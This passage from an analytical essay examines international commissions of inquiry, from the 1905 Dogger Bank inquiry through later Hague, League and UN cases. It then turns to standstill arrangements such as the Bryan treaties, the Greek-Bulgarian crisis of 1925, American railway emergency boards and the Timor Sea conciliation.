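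| Were there torpedo boats among the trawlers or nearby? | No | Majority, with the Russian member dissenting |
| Was the admiral justified in opening fire? | No | Majority, with the Russian member dissenting |
| Did the firing to starboard go on too long? | Yes | Majority |
| Why did the firing to port continue? | Too little information to say | No finding |
| Did he try to spare boats he recognised as trawlers? | Yes, he did everything he could | Unanimous |
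| Could he reasonably sail on afterwards? | Yes, because he could not be sure the danger was over | Unanimous |
| Should he have reported the damaged boats when he passed Dover? | Yes, and they regretted that he had not | Majority |

The commissioners also offered an explanation, but only as a supposition. The Aurora was apparently showing no light when seen from astern, and the flagship's lookouts may have taken her for a torpedo boat. The Russian commissioner, Admiral Dubasov, recorded his conviction that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. In the last paragraph, the commissioners said that their findings did not "cast any discredit upon the military qualities or the humanity" of Rozhestvensky or his men.

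Britain got the findings it most needed. All five admirals cleared the fishermen, and the majority called the opening of fire "not justifiable". According to *The North Sea Outrage*, an April 1905 article in New Zealand's Otago Witness, the Hull men had worried most about being accused of sheltering torpedo boats. Russia got a finding that its admiral's orders were reasonable in wartime, and its own version of events went on the record. All five also approved of his efforts to spare the trawlers and his decision to sail on. The report's last paragraph allowed the Russian government to pay compensation for a mistake without disgracing a fleet still on its way to battle.

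The same article, relying on the newspaper Écho de Paris, describes how the admirals arrived at this wording. The British commissioner, Beaumont, wanted the report to say that Rozhestvensky "had no right to fire". Dubasov refused to sign that, the French admiral intervened, and Beaumont and his American colleague gave way. When Beaumont asked for at least a censure, Dubasov objected that wounding Russian pride might stir up "fresh passions". The dialogue may be embroidered, since the story is second-hand and the article is openly hostile to Russia, but the final text does use the milder phrase.

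Newspapers noticed the compromise at once. *The Russian Outrage* (1905), in the Otago Witness, collected their reactions. London's Chronicle wrote that Britain had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions. The Russian press emphasized the compliments, and American papers were sarcastic about what they saw as a whitewash.

The Spectator (1905) defended the last paragraph, arguing that the commissioners had to judge the shooting on the actual facts, but the admiral's skill and humanity on the facts as he believed them to be. This argument is convincing about his humanity but less so about his military qualities, because another Russian admiral, Fölkersam, had met the same fishing fleet shortly before, turned a searchlight on the nearest boats, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

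Russia paid £65,000 in compensation, a sum the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, confirmed in the House of Commons in November 1906 (Hansard, 1906). The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* gives a roughly equal figure of about $300,000. The British government spent about £11,200 on the procedure, including its half of the commission's costs and a separate inquiry at Hull.

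### Why Britain and Russia did not go to war

The commission deserves only part of the credit people gave it at the time for preventing a war, because the worst danger had passed before the admirals met. The British government told its navy on 11 November 1904 that the crisis was over, two weeks before the two states signed the agreement.

By then Russia had accepted the inquiry, according to The Conversation, after Britain threatened to use the Royal Navy to keep the Russian fleet from leaving Vigo, in Spain. Russia was already fighting Japan, Britain's ally, and could hardly fight a second war.

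Both governments also had longer-term reasons to keep the peace. Smith (1955), in *Anglo-Russian Relations and the Dogger Bank Incident 1902-1905*, argues that Britain wanted to settle its colonial quarrels with Russia as Germany became more hostile, and that France had worked for decades to bring the two together. This may explain why the Permanent Court of Arbitration credits France with suggesting the commission. The Conversation credits the British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, with designing it, and both accounts could be true. Lebow (1978), in *Accidentes y crisis*, adds a more general reason for doubt, arguing that true accidents very rarely grow into international crises.

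The promise of an inquiry probably did more to prevent war than the report did. It gave Lansdowne an answer to the newspapers demanding action, and it let the Russian fleet continue its voyage without admission of guilt. The report could still have revived the quarrel. On 22 February Reuters sent out a forecast, later shown to be false, that the admirals had found against Britain on all the main points. The Otago Witness correspondent thought public feeling was then nearly as dangerous as in the first days after the shooting. He was not a calm observer, but Reuters did publish an apology, saying somebody had used the agency to mislead the public.

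### Four later inquiries

Governments used the Hague procedure four more times, with narrower questions in most cases.

| Ship and parties | Question | Time from agreement to report | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavignano (France and Italy, 1912) | Exactly where did Italian warships seize a French steamer and fire on two Tunisian boats? | About two months | Only approximate zones |
| Tiger (Spain and Germany, 1918) | Was a Norwegian steamer in Spanish waters when a German submarine attacked and sank it? | About three months | Inside when chased and seized, outside when sunk |
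| Tubantia (Netherlands and Germany, 1922) | Did a German submarine torpedo a Dutch liner, or did the liner hit a stray torpedo? | Ten or eleven months | A German submarine torpedoed it, on purpose or by mistake |
| Red Crusader (Denmark and Britain, 1962) | Had a British trawler fished illegally off the Faroe Islands, and what happened during its arrest? | About four months | It was in the closed area, but nobody proved it had fished, and the Danish gunfire was unjustified |

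In the Tavignano case, France wanted compensation because it believed the vessels had been in Tunisian waters, where Italy had no right to act. Italy placed them on the high seas. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Case of the Tavignano, the Camouna and the Gaulois*, the governments asked for the "exact geographic point" of each event. The commissioners visited the area and compared the documents, but could only place the steamer within a four-sided zone and the small boats within circles half a mile in radius. This did not settle whether the vessels had been in Tunisian waters. The governments agreed to arbitration, then settled the case themselves in May 1913, with Italy to pay 5,000 francs. The commissioners were right not to claim more precision than they had, and the governments evidently did not need a precise answer to agree on a modest payment.

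Spain and Germany chose their question more cleverly in the Tiger case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Steamship Tiger* explains that they asked only a question of fact, but the answer would also establish, at first sight, whether Germany had broken international law. They agreed beforehand to treat the answer as final, which made this inquiry binding. The German member signed the report but attached an opinion disputing that Spain had proved its case. The commission finished in early November 1918, about eighteen months after the sinking and days before the armistice.

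The Tubantia inquiry best shows how commissioners weigh evidence. The liner sank in the North Sea in March 1916, but the Dutch and German governments did not agree on an inquiry until 1921. The International Commission of Inquiry (1922) began with the ship's crew. An officer on the bridge and a lookout had each seen a white streak in the water heading for the ship. The officer shouted "Look there!" just before the explosion, and three others, including the captain, heard him. Germany's agent pointed out that the witnesses differed on some details and had added more under repeated questioning. The commissioners agreed, and accepted that people easily imagine such things. They still believed the testimony because it was clear on the main point and what some witnesses saw fitted what others heard.

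The physical evidence supported the same conclusion. Searchers had found pieces of a torpedo in the liner's lifeboats, some of them stamped with the number 2033, and the German admiralty had identified that torpedo as belonging to the submarine UB 13. Germany replied that the submarine had fired number 2033 at a British destroyer ten days earlier and missed, so the liner must have struck it as it drifted. It also produced a copy of the submarine's log, which recorded an attack elsewhere that night on a smaller ship with only one light. Germany had lost the commander's original report along with most of its submarine records, some in the retreat from Flanders and some in the revolution of 1918.

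The two governments' experts then disagreed about where a floating torpedo would have drifted in ten days. The Dutch expert put it at least 19 nautical miles from the wreck, and the German expert said the method was too crude and ignored the wind. The commissioners declined to rely on either calculation, so they could not rule out that a stray torpedo had been in the liner's path. But from the size of the hole and the damage inside the ship, they thought it more likely that the torpedo had exploded several metres below the waterline, too deep for a floating one. They also noted that clerks had copied the torpedo's number several times and could easily have made a mistake in the list.

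An oceanographer chosen by the commission might have helped, since both people who had studied the currents worked for one of the parties. The drift mattered less than the agreement among the eyewitnesses, the fragments and the damage, none of which would have been enough alone. The commissioners, including the German one, signed a report in which they concluded with "conviction" that a German submarine had fired the torpedo, and said that the question of whether it had done so knowingly must "remain in suspense".

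The commissioners used several degrees of certainty but did not say how much proof each required. Modern investigators are usually more explicit. UN human rights inquiries commonly ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. That is a lower standard than the "more likely than not" test of a civil court, and much lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial. A low standard suits a decision about whether to investigate further, but it suits a finding of blame less well, because the accused government can correctly reply that no court would convict on it. A commission can avoid part of that argument by fixing its standard before it hears the evidence, when neither side knows which of them the standard will favour.

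The facts were less obscure in the Red Crusader case. A Danish fisheries vessel arrested the trawler in May 1961 and put two men aboard. The skipper locked them up and made for home, and the Danish captain opened fire. Setting up the commission took until November because, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1961), it was hard to find qualified people who were willing to serve. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident*, the commission found that the trawler had been inside the forbidden line for fourteen minutes with its gear not stowed, and had escaped from a valid arrest. It also found that none of this justified such violent action, and that the Danish captain should have tried other means first.

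Britain accepted the findings as final, as it had promised in the agreement, and thanked the commissioners, according to Hansard (1962). Denmark's agent had already found the British repair bill reasonable. But in July, four months after the report, a minister said only that the two governments were still in communication about it (Hansard, 1962). Denmark also told Britain that it had no present intention of changing the rules that allowed its inspectors to fire live rounds as a last resort, according to another Hansard entry. The commission had ended the argument about what happened but had not settled who would pay or what Danish captains would do next time. The court's summaries of the Tiger and Tubantia cases do not record whether Germany paid anything.

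### When findings settle nothing

An inquiry can establish the facts competently and still have almost no effect. On 18 September 1931 an explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden in Manchuria, and the Japanese army began to occupy the region. In December the League of Nations decided to send a commission led by the British peer Lord Lytton. Japan and China had both promised the League not to make matters worse, but by the time the commission reached Manchuria in April 1932, Japan had set up a nominally independent state there, Manchukuo.

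Lytton's commission published its report in October 1932. It found that the Japanese operations on the night of the explosion were not legitimate self-defence, but allowed that officers on the spot might have thought they were. A similar distinction had helped Russia accept the Dogger Bank report. The commission also proposed terms, including self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. Japan had formally recognised Manchukuo a few weeks earlier and was not going to withdraw that recognition. In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report based on the commission's work. Japan cast the only vote against it and left the League.

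A faster commission would have had a better chance in 1931, though probably still not a good one. The Japanese army wanted Manchuria and was using the incident to get it, so a correct account of the explosion could not remove its motive. In 1904, by contrast, neither government stood to gain anything from the shooting of the fishermen.

Separate investigations of the same event can reach opposite conclusions, as they did in the Gaza flotilla case. On 31 May 2010 Israeli forces boarded ships that were trying to break the blockade of Gaza, and killed nine people on the Turkish ship Mavi Marmara. A tenth died later of his wounds. In September 2010 a UN Human Rights Council mission reported that the blockade was unlawful and the force disproportionate. In January 2011 an Israeli commission found both the blockade and the boarding lawful, and a Turkish commission soon found both unlawful.

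The UN Secretary-General had meanwhile appointed a panel under Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, with one Israeli and one Turkish member. It could not compel witnesses and worked mainly from the two national reports. In September 2011 it found that the blockade was legal but that Israel had used excessive and unreasonable force, and it criticised the flotilla's organisers as reckless. The Israeli and Turkish members each dissented from the findings against their own government. By then each side could cite an official report that supported the view it already held. Turkey expelled the Israeli ambassador that week.

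Yet the panel had also recommended that Israel express regret and compensate the victims and their families. Israel apologised in March 2013, with President Obama as go-between, and agreed in 2016 to pay $20 million. The panel's terms were fairly close to the eventual settlement, even though its findings had persuaded neither side. Its task would have been easier if the two governments had agreed on one investigation before anyone published a report, because governments find it hard to abandon their own findings after announcing them.

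In the third case the accused government had no part in the investigation. The South Korean warship Cheonan sank on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. South Korea investigated with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, recovered parts of a torpedo from the seabed, and announced in May that a North Korean submarine had sunk the ship. North Korea denied it and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused to receive them on those terms. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out, and took note of both South Korea's findings and North Korea's denial.

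The physical evidence was similar to that in the Tubantia inquiry. There, however, Germany had its own agent, experts and commissioner, and could test each piece of evidence before anyone reached a conclusion. North Korea could dismiss the investigation as its enemy's work, though it might well have rejected a joint inquiry too. Germany had a new government by 1922, which could more easily accept a finding about its predecessor's navy, while North Korea's leaders would have been admitting to their own attack.

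### The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission

A permanent body could in principle avoid the delays of setting up a new commission after each incident. The fifteen-member International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission exists to investigate alleged serious violations of the laws of war. States provided for it in Article 90 of the first additional protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and it was established in 1991. More than seventy states have accepted its competence in advance, but it can investigate only when all the parties to a conflict have consented, either in advance or for the particular case. It did not conduct its first investigation until 2017.

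On 23 April 2017 an explosion hit a vehicle of the OSCE's monitoring mission in the part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists. It killed an American paramedic and injured two other people. No state had brought a complaint, but the OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic investigation under an agreement between the two organisations. The investigators concluded within about four months that the vehicle had hit a recently laid anti-vehicle mine and that the OSCE had not been the target. They did not try to establish who was criminally responsible.

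The finding was useful to the OSCE because a deliberate attack on monitors would have been a reason to withdraw them. The commission succeeded partly because it chose a question that neither side had much reason to obstruct. This success is less encouraging for the Article 90 procedure, which depends on governments at war agreeing to let outsiders examine their conduct. Russia withdrew its advance acceptance of the commission's competence in 2019.

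### Whether to assign fault

Dubasov objected in 1905 that a finding of fault can inflame the dispute it is meant to calm. Governments raised a similar worry at the second Hague conference two years later. According to The Conversation, Russia itself proposed removing the formal limits confining commissions to fact-finding, and other delegates resisted because they feared laying the groundwork for an international criminal court. The opposite argument is that a commission that avoids the question of fault leaves the victims' main grievance unresolved.

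Inquiries have never very clearly separated finding facts from judging fault. Becker (2023), in *Challenging Some Baseline Assumptions about the Evolution of International Commissions of Inquiry*, argues that inquiries dealt with questions of international law long before the modern UN commissions. The Tiger commissioners answered a legal question by measuring a distance from the coast, and the Red Crusader commissioners judged whether a captain's use of force was justified, although nobody had asked them about the law.

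The cases do not show that findings of fault generally make disputes worse. Commissioners criticised a Russian admiral and a Danish captain, and both governments stayed on good enough terms with Britain to discuss the consequences. Japan and Turkey did react angrily to reports, but Japan had already taken the territory, and Turkey was at least as angry about Israel's refusal to apologise. Avoiding findings of fault has a poor record. The Security Council's carefully worded statement on the sinking of the Cheonan neither blamed North Korea nor accepted its denial, and in November 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island, killing four people. It would be too much to attribute that attack to the wording, but the wording did not calm the dispute.

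Whether the accused government wants to be finished with the incident seems to matter more than whether it took part in the inquiry. Participation alone does not explain the difference, since Turkey and Israel each had a member on the Palmer panel, and Japan itself had proposed that the League send a commission. A government that wants to be finished with the incident can use a finding of fault as a reason to pay, and present this as respect for an impartial body. There are too few cases to be confident of this, and governments that accept a joint inquiry probably want peace more than those that refuse one.

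How the commissioners describe fault also matters. The admirals of 1905 condemned the decision to fire but accepted that Rozhestvensky had believed he was under attack. The Tubantia commissioners identified the attacker but did not decide whether the attack was deliberate. Identifying the attacker is usually enough for compensation, since the owners have lost their ship whether or not the submarine's commander knew what he was firing at. It is not enough if the victims want someone punished, or if the other government needs to know whether a similar attack is likely.

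## Keeping the dispute from worsening during the procedure

An inquiry usually takes months, and in that time either government can retaliate, reinforce its border posts or seize more of what it claims. Many procedures therefore include a standstill, a promise not to take hostile or irreversible steps while the procedure runs.

Starting an investigation can reduce the danger even before it produces findings. A leader under pressure to retaliate can say that it would be wrong to act before the facts are known, as the British government could after the Dogger Bank shooting. Setting a date for the report helps, because the public will accept a two-month wait more readily than an open-ended one. The standstill also makes it easier for other governments to judge each side's conduct. They may not know which army fired first in the original clash, but if both sides have promised not to advance,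 it is usually clear which one has advanced.

The promise has to be fairly specific to have this effect. Its drafters must decide how long it lasts, which steps it rules out, who checks that both sides comply, and what each side may do when it ends.

### A year's delay before war

William Jennings Bryan, US Secretary of State from 1913 to 1915, negotiated a set of treaties whose main purpose was delay. On 26 July 1914, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, he announced in an interview, printed as *Progress of the Peace Treaties*, that the Senate had about twenty of them before it.

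Britain signed a treaty with the United States in September 1914, six weeks into its war with Germany. The *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (UK Treaty Series, 1914) sent any dispute that diplomacy had failed to settle to a permanent commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments agreed on the fifth member. The commission had to report within a year of declaring its investigation open, unless the governments agreed to change that period. Neither government could declare war or begin hostilities before the report, but both were free to act as they liked afterwards.

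The British treaty prohibited fighting during the investigation but very little else. Either government could still build warships, call up reserves or impose an embargo. The treaty lacked the clause in Bryan's first treaty, signed with El Salvador in 1913, that barred both countries from expanding their military programmes during an investigation unless a third power threatened them.

Supporters of the treaties hoped that the delay itself would help prevent war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bryan Treaties*, but no crisis ever tested this. The only known use of a Bryan treaty was in 1990, when nobody feared a war between the two parties, the United States and Chile. They used their treaty to set compensation for the 1976 car bombing in Washington that killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister.

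Article 12 of the League of Nations Covenant used the same idea. Members with a dispute serious enough to cause a rupture had to take it to arbitration or to the League's Council. The Council had six months to report, and the members promised not to go to war until three months after the report. The delay could last nine months, less than Bryan's year, but it continued after the findings came out. This seems an improvement, because a government may be angriest just after reading an unfavourable report, and both governments need time to consider any terms in it.

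Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of this promise faced economic sanctions. But a government could deny that its actions amounted to war, as Italy did when it bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu in 1923. A standstill that names particular acts, such as crossing a line or moving troops, leaves less room for this argument.

### Greece and Bulgaria, 1925

Two years after Corfu, the League stopped a border war with a much shorter and stricter standstill. On 19 October 1925, a clash between frontier guards killed a Greek captain and at least one of his soldiers. The student magazine New Histories (2011) retells a version in which the soldier had chased his dog across the border. The Foundation of the Hellenic World's *The Greek-Bulgarian crisis of 1925* lists a captain and two soldiers as killed, and adds that Greece's dictator, Theodoros Pangalos, believed the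 incident was part of a wider Bulgarian plan to invade. He demanded an apology and six million drachmas. When he received neither, he sent troops into Bulgaria.

Bulgaria's appeal reached Geneva on the morning of 23 October. The League's Secretary-General telegraphed Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister and then president of the Council. By one o'clock Briand had sent both governments an urgent order to cease hostilities. Greece had ordered a general offensive for 8.30 the next morning, according to *A Close Shave*, a press report on the later inquiry. The Greek attacks stopped once the government heard of Briand's demand, according to EBSCO's account of the crisis.

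The Council met in Paris on 26 October and gave the two governments 24 hours to order their troops back behind the frontier and 60 hours to complete the withdrawal. Military attachés from the nearby British, French and Italian legations went to the frontier to report on whether the governments complied. *Peace in the Balkans*, a cable of 30 October, reported that the attachés would stay until the commission of inquiry could take over. By then Athens had announced that its troops had withdrawn. The two sides had exchanged shots once during the withdrawal, when Bulgarian soldiers followed the retreating Greeks too closely, according to the New Zealand Times' *Balkan Dispute Over* (1925). Because neutral officers were nearby, neither government could easily use the incident as a new grievance.

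Bulgaria counted 26 soldiers and 24 civilians killed or wounded in the Greek bombardment and another eleven soldiers missing, as the Nelson Evening Mail's *Quick Action* (1925) reported. (Some later accounts give fifty Bulgarian dead, which may be the same count with the wounded turned into deaths.)

Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador to Spain, led the commission of inquiry. Its other members were a French officer, an Italian officer and two civilians, one Dutch and one Swedish. The commission could decide who was responsible, propose ways of preventing another clash and set an indemnity. Both governments had already said they would accept the Council's decision, so the outcome was closer to binding than in most inquiries. The commission presented its report on 3 December, just over six weeks after the clash. According to EBSCO's summary, it blamed Bulgaria for the original incident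 and Greece for invading when it could have gone to the League.

The Council endorsed the findings that month. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told members that Greece had acted without premeditation, but had not needed operations over twenty kilometres to recover one small post. Greece paid the indemnity, which a press cable, *League of Nations*, gives as 30 million leva (about £45,000 at the time), due within two months.

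The speed owed a great deal to the great powers. Britain, France and Italy all wanted the fighting over, and the British navy could have cut off Greece's trade by sea. Italy had earlier seized the Greek island of Corfu after an Italian general died in an ambush on Greek soil, and Greece ended up paying Italy. As New Histories points out, Pangalos apparently took this as a precedent, but he discovered that it did not apply to a small state. The 1925 case is good evidence that a quick order to stop can prevent a war if the strongest powers support it, but it gives little indication of what would have happened if one of them had been the invader.

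### Bolivia and Paraguay, 1929

Bolivia and Paraguay both claimed the Chaco, a large, thinly populated plain west of the Paraguay river. On 5 December 1928, Paraguayan troops attacked a Bolivian outpost, Fortín Vanguardia, and Bolivia retaliated by taking Fortín Boquerón from Paraguay. A Pan-American conference on conciliation was then meeting in Washington, and the two governments agreed there on 3 January 1929 to set up a commission with members from both countries and from the United States, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Uruguay. They promised to suspend hostilities and to stop massing troops where their outposts faced each other until the commission gave its findings. They also agreed that its investigation would not cover the territorial question.

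The commission sat from 13 March to 13 September 1929. *Bolivia-Paraguay Dispute*, a comment in the American Journal of International Law, lists its achievements as mutual forgiveness of the offences, a return to the situation before 5 December, and renewed diplomatic relations. Neither side owed the other any money. The commission asked Uruguay to send an officer to each of the two forts to watch the restoration.

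This was slow to carry out. Documents in the US State Department's *Acceptance by Bolivia and Paraguay of the Uruguayan formula* show that in January 1930 the two governments were still corresponding with Washington about a Uruguayan plan for doing so, and they completed the exchange only that July. Meanwhile, the claim to the Chaco remained open. On 31 August 1929, less than two weeks before the commission expired, its chairman, General Frank McCoy of the United States, had sent both delegations a note on what diplomats called the "basic question", but nothing came of it.

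Outside pressure was much weaker than in 1925. The United States relied on persuasion, and no state threatened a blockade. Argentina, the neighbour with the most influence over Paraguay, declined a seat on the commission. In June 1932, while a group of neutral governments was again trying to help, Bolivian troops took a Paraguayan fort at Lake Pitiantuta. The war that followed lasted three years and killed nearly 100,000 people.

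The commission settled the incident the governments had given it, so it would be unfair to blame it for this. The difference in pressure explains only part of the contrast with 1925. Greece was not trying to acquire the land it had invaded, so once its troops had gone home and it had paid, little remained to fight about. In the Chaco, restoring the earlier position put two armies back where they had clashed, and the standstill had ended when the commission did. Governments that want to keep a territorial claim out of an inquiry probably need a truce that lasts until they have dealt with the claim elsewhere.

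### American railway disputes

Two cases are too few to isolate the effect of a standstill. Labour disputes on American railways provide many more cases, although the parties are companies and unions.

Congress passed the Railway Labor Act in 1926 and extended it to airlines in 1936. If bargaining over a new contract fails, the National Mediation Board, a federal agency, mediates and then offers binding arbitration. If either side refuses arbitration, a 30-day cooling-off period begins. When the agency thinks a stoppage would deprive part of the country of essential transport, it tells the President, who may appoint an emergency board under section 10 of the act. The board investigates and recommends terms that either side may refuse, so the procedure is effectively non-binding conciliation.

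While the board works, and for 30 days after it reports, neither side may change the conditions that led to the dispute unless the other agrees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action* (2023), the Supreme Court has interpreted this rule as barring unions from striking and "management from doing anything that would justify a strike". A court can enforce the rule with an injunction, which governments in a border dispute normally cannot get.

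In 1981, Congress added section 9A, which sets a longer procedure for commuter railways. The periods below come mainly from the National Mediation Board's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026).

| | Section 10 | Section 9A |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Airlines and most railways | Publicly funded commuter railways |
| How a board starts | The President decides | Either party, or the governor of an affected state, asks for one |
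| First standstill | Until 30 days after the report, about 60 days in all | 120 days from the board's creation |
| Second board | None | Chooses the most reasonable of the final offers |
| Further standstill | Only by agreement or an act of Congress | Until 60 days after the second report |

Presidents appointed eleven boards between 1928 and 1934 and about 165 more over the next three decades, according to the National Academy of Arbitrators. The numbering reached 254 in January 2026, but it includes the commuter boards and at least one board created under another law (number 189, marked as an exception in a list titled *Presidential Emergency Boards*), so it is not a count of section 10 cases. Still, boards have clearly become rarer, from about five a year before the mid-1960s to between one and two a year since.

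How often the procedure fails depends on what counts as failure. Congress had intervened eighteen times before the 2022 dispute, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Congress Has Intervened 18 Times in Railroad Labor Negotiations*, or about once for every fourteen numbered boards. This ratio overstates the procedure's success, because it leaves out strikes that Congress allowed and because some of the disputes would have ended in agreement anyway. The procedure worked well in the national freight dispute of 2011. The parties extended the final cooling-off period several times and reached agreement in April 2012 without a strike, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

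The next national freight dispute, in 2022, went less smoothly. President Biden appointed a board on 15 July, and a month later it recommended raises of 24 per cent over five years and $5,000 in bonuses. It also recommended that the unions drop their demand for paid sick leave. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on 15 September, one day before a strike could begin. Eight unions ratified it and four rejected it. The remaining standstill was due to end on 9 December. On 2 December Biden signed a law imposing the tentative agreements on everyone, which in effect put the board's recommendations into force. A separate measure to add sick leave won a majority in the Senate, 52 to 43, but needed 60 votes.

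The standstill prevented a strike in 2022 mainly by giving Congress time to act, so the case is weak evidence for non-binding terms. The possibility of a law may also have discouraged compromise, because a company that expects Congress to impose the board's terms has little reason to offer better ones. Northrup (1990), in *The Railway Labor Act*, argued that the act had hindered settlements more than it had helped them. He had chaired one of three boards set up in the early 1980s, when commuter lines passed from federal to state control. Strikes followed all three, and the longest, around Philadelphia, lasted about two months. Northrup attributed the strikes partly to the difference between railway and city transit pay, which a longer procedure would not have changed.

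The most recent commuter rail disputes also ended in strikes, though much shorter ones. At New Jersey Transit, a second board found in its January 2025 report that the railway's final offer was the most reasonable, according to Railway Age's *National Mediation Board*. The engineers struck for three days in May before settling.

*Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 254* (2026) documents in detail a longer dispute, at the Long Island Rail Road. The contracts of five unions, with about 3,500 members, had been open to renegotiation since June 2023. Mediation ended on 18 August 2025, and three standstills followed with no gap between them. The two sides agreed on raises for the first three years but not for the fourth. In October the first board recommended 4.5 per cent for that year and a payment of $3,000 to each worker. It rejected nearly all the changes to work rules that the railway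 wanted.

After that the two sides mostly wrote letters. The railway asked for a meeting on work rules. Before meeting, the unions wanted written proposals worth at least as much as the board's terms, but the railway refused to accept preconditions. They still had not met when a public hearing took place in mid-November. In February the unions made a final offer of 5 per cent for the fourth year, and the railway offered 3 per cent. Lassen (2026) reported in *Second Presidential Emergency Board finds for unions in dispute with LIRR* that the second board chose the unions' offer on 16 March 2026 and that the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the railway, rejected the finding.

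The last standstill expired in mid-May, nine months after mediation had ended, and the unions went on strike at 12:01 a.m. on a Saturday. They had a deal by Monday, after federal mediators pressed both sides to resume talks, according to AP's *Negotiators reach a deal to end strike*. Before the full agreement was public, City Journal's *Hochul’s Measured Victory in the LIRR Strike* (2026) reported a 4.5 per cent raise in the fourth year and $3,000 per worker. Both terms match what the first board had proposed seven months earlier.

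The first board evidently understood what terms the parties could accept. But the long standstill gave them little reason to accept the board's proposal, since each could hope for something better from the next board and neither was losing pay or fares. They settled within three days once both were losing money. A shorter procedure might have produced the same agreement by Christmas, perhaps also after a short strike. A standstill keeps the parties from making matters worse, but someone still has to get them talking, as the Timor Sea commissioners did by starting with confidence-building steps.

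### Who gains from the delay

An old objection to standstills is that delay rarely affects both sides equally. It takes away the advantage of the side that is ready first and helps the side that is still arming. In 1899 Count Münster, Germany's chief delegate at the Hague conference, told his American counterpart that arbitration would only give Germany's rivals time to prepare, because Germany could mobilise in ten days and they could not.

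The Chaco case partly supports the objection. Bolivia had signed a large arms contract with the British firm Vickers in 1926. Paraguay mobilised in December 1928 and found its army badly short of weapons. The settlement of 1929 gave both countries almost three years to arm, and Paraguay, which had more to gain from the time, went on to win the war. The promise not to mass troops near the outposts did not stop either country from buying weapons abroad. A wider ban like the one in Bryan's treaty with El Salvador would have addressed this, but it is harder to monitor, and a government that fears a third neighbour will not readily accept it.

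Delay can also favour whichever side already holds what is in dispute. Japan used the months before the Lytton Commission arrived to set up a new state in Manchuria. In 1925, an order to stop in place would have similarly rewarded Greece by leaving its troops on Bulgarian soil during the inquiry. The Council instead required withdrawal first, so neither government gained by dragging out the investigation. Such a requirement works only if someone can make the occupier leave, and no one was willing to try in Manchuria.

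An employer saves money for as long as old wages stay in force, and back pay is the usual remedy in railway disputes. The Long Island workers spent almost three years on their old wages, but both final offers backdated the raises to June 2023. This removed most of the railway's gain from waiting, apart from inflation and the use of the money. Governments could do something similar by paying the revenue from a disputed oil field into a joint account until they settle. They can also agree that nothing done during the standstill will strengthen either side's legal claim. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, no activity while the treaty is in force can support a claim to territory there.

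These terms do not help much against a government that intends to attack as soon as it is ready, and a long standstill may leave its opponent worse off than no standstill. In most incidents, neither side plans to attack, and the danger comes from anger, public pressure or a mistaken belief that an attack is under way. In those cases, a few weeks' delay with neutral observers present does little harm to either government. A government that expects to be much weaker in a year has good reason to insist on a short standstill and a freeze on reinforcements before it agrees to wait.

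## Drafting a settlement proposal

A standstill gives the commission time to find terms that both governments might accept. Conciliators usually work in stages. They ask each government for a written statement of its position, then discuss with each one separately what it needs and why. They summarize the dispute in their own words in an issues paper and let both governments correct it. Next they circulate a private draft of possible terms and revise it as the governments respond. The final version is usually a package, negotiated on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Either government can therefore offer a concession on one point and withdraw it if it gets too little on the others.

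The Timor Sea conciliation went through all these stages, and the commissioners' report describes them in unusual detail.

### What Timor-Leste and Australia wanted

Timor-Leste and Australia are about 243 nautical miles apart at their nearest point. Each can claim at least 200 nautical miles of seabed, so their claims overlap. Timor-Leste wanted a single boundary along the median line, halfway between the coasts. Australia wanted a separate boundary for the seabed because it regarded the Timor Trough, a deep trench close to Timor, as a gap between two continental shelves. Timor-Leste replied that the trough was only a "crumple zone" within one shelf.

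The lines at the eastern and western ends of the boundary attracted less attention but mattered more. *A new path to dispute settlement* (Schofield and Strating, 2018) highlights the eastern line, which runs through the Greater Sunrise gas fields.

Earlier treaties had shared out the petroleum without settling the boundary. A 2002 treaty gave Timor-Leste 90 per cent of the revenue from a joint area but placed only 20.1 per cent of the Greater Sunrise fields inside it, so Timor-Leste's share of those fields was about 18 per cent. A 2006 treaty, CMATS, raised that share to half but suspended any settlement of permanent boundaries. Australia unsuccessfully objected to the commission's competence, mainly on the ground that CMATS ruled out conciliation.

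### Removing obstacles first

Before turning to the boundary, the commissioners looked for steps that would make serious talks possible. In October 2016 they met each delegation separately in Singapore and kept no formal record. They had expected to leave all the existing treaties in place during the conciliation, but after listening to both sides they decided that CMATS was an obstacle. On 13 October they proposed a timetable of steps.

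Timor-Leste was to end CMATS, alone or jointly with Australia, and withdraw its two pending arbitrations. Australia's latest offer of exploration licences included an area that Timor-Leste claimed, and Australia was to remove it. Both governments were to commit in writing to negotiating permanent boundaries, and to speak about the conciliation in public with some optimism. The commissioners also asked senior members of each delegation for a friendly comment about the other side to put in a press release.

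Australia declined to end CMATS jointly, but it accepted Timor-Leste's right to end it alone and agreed on the legal effects. In January 2017 the two foreign ministers and the commission issued a joint statement that the 2002 treaty would stay in force, which mattered to the oil companies working under it. Timor-Leste withdrew the arbitrations on 20 January, and CMATS ended on 10 April.

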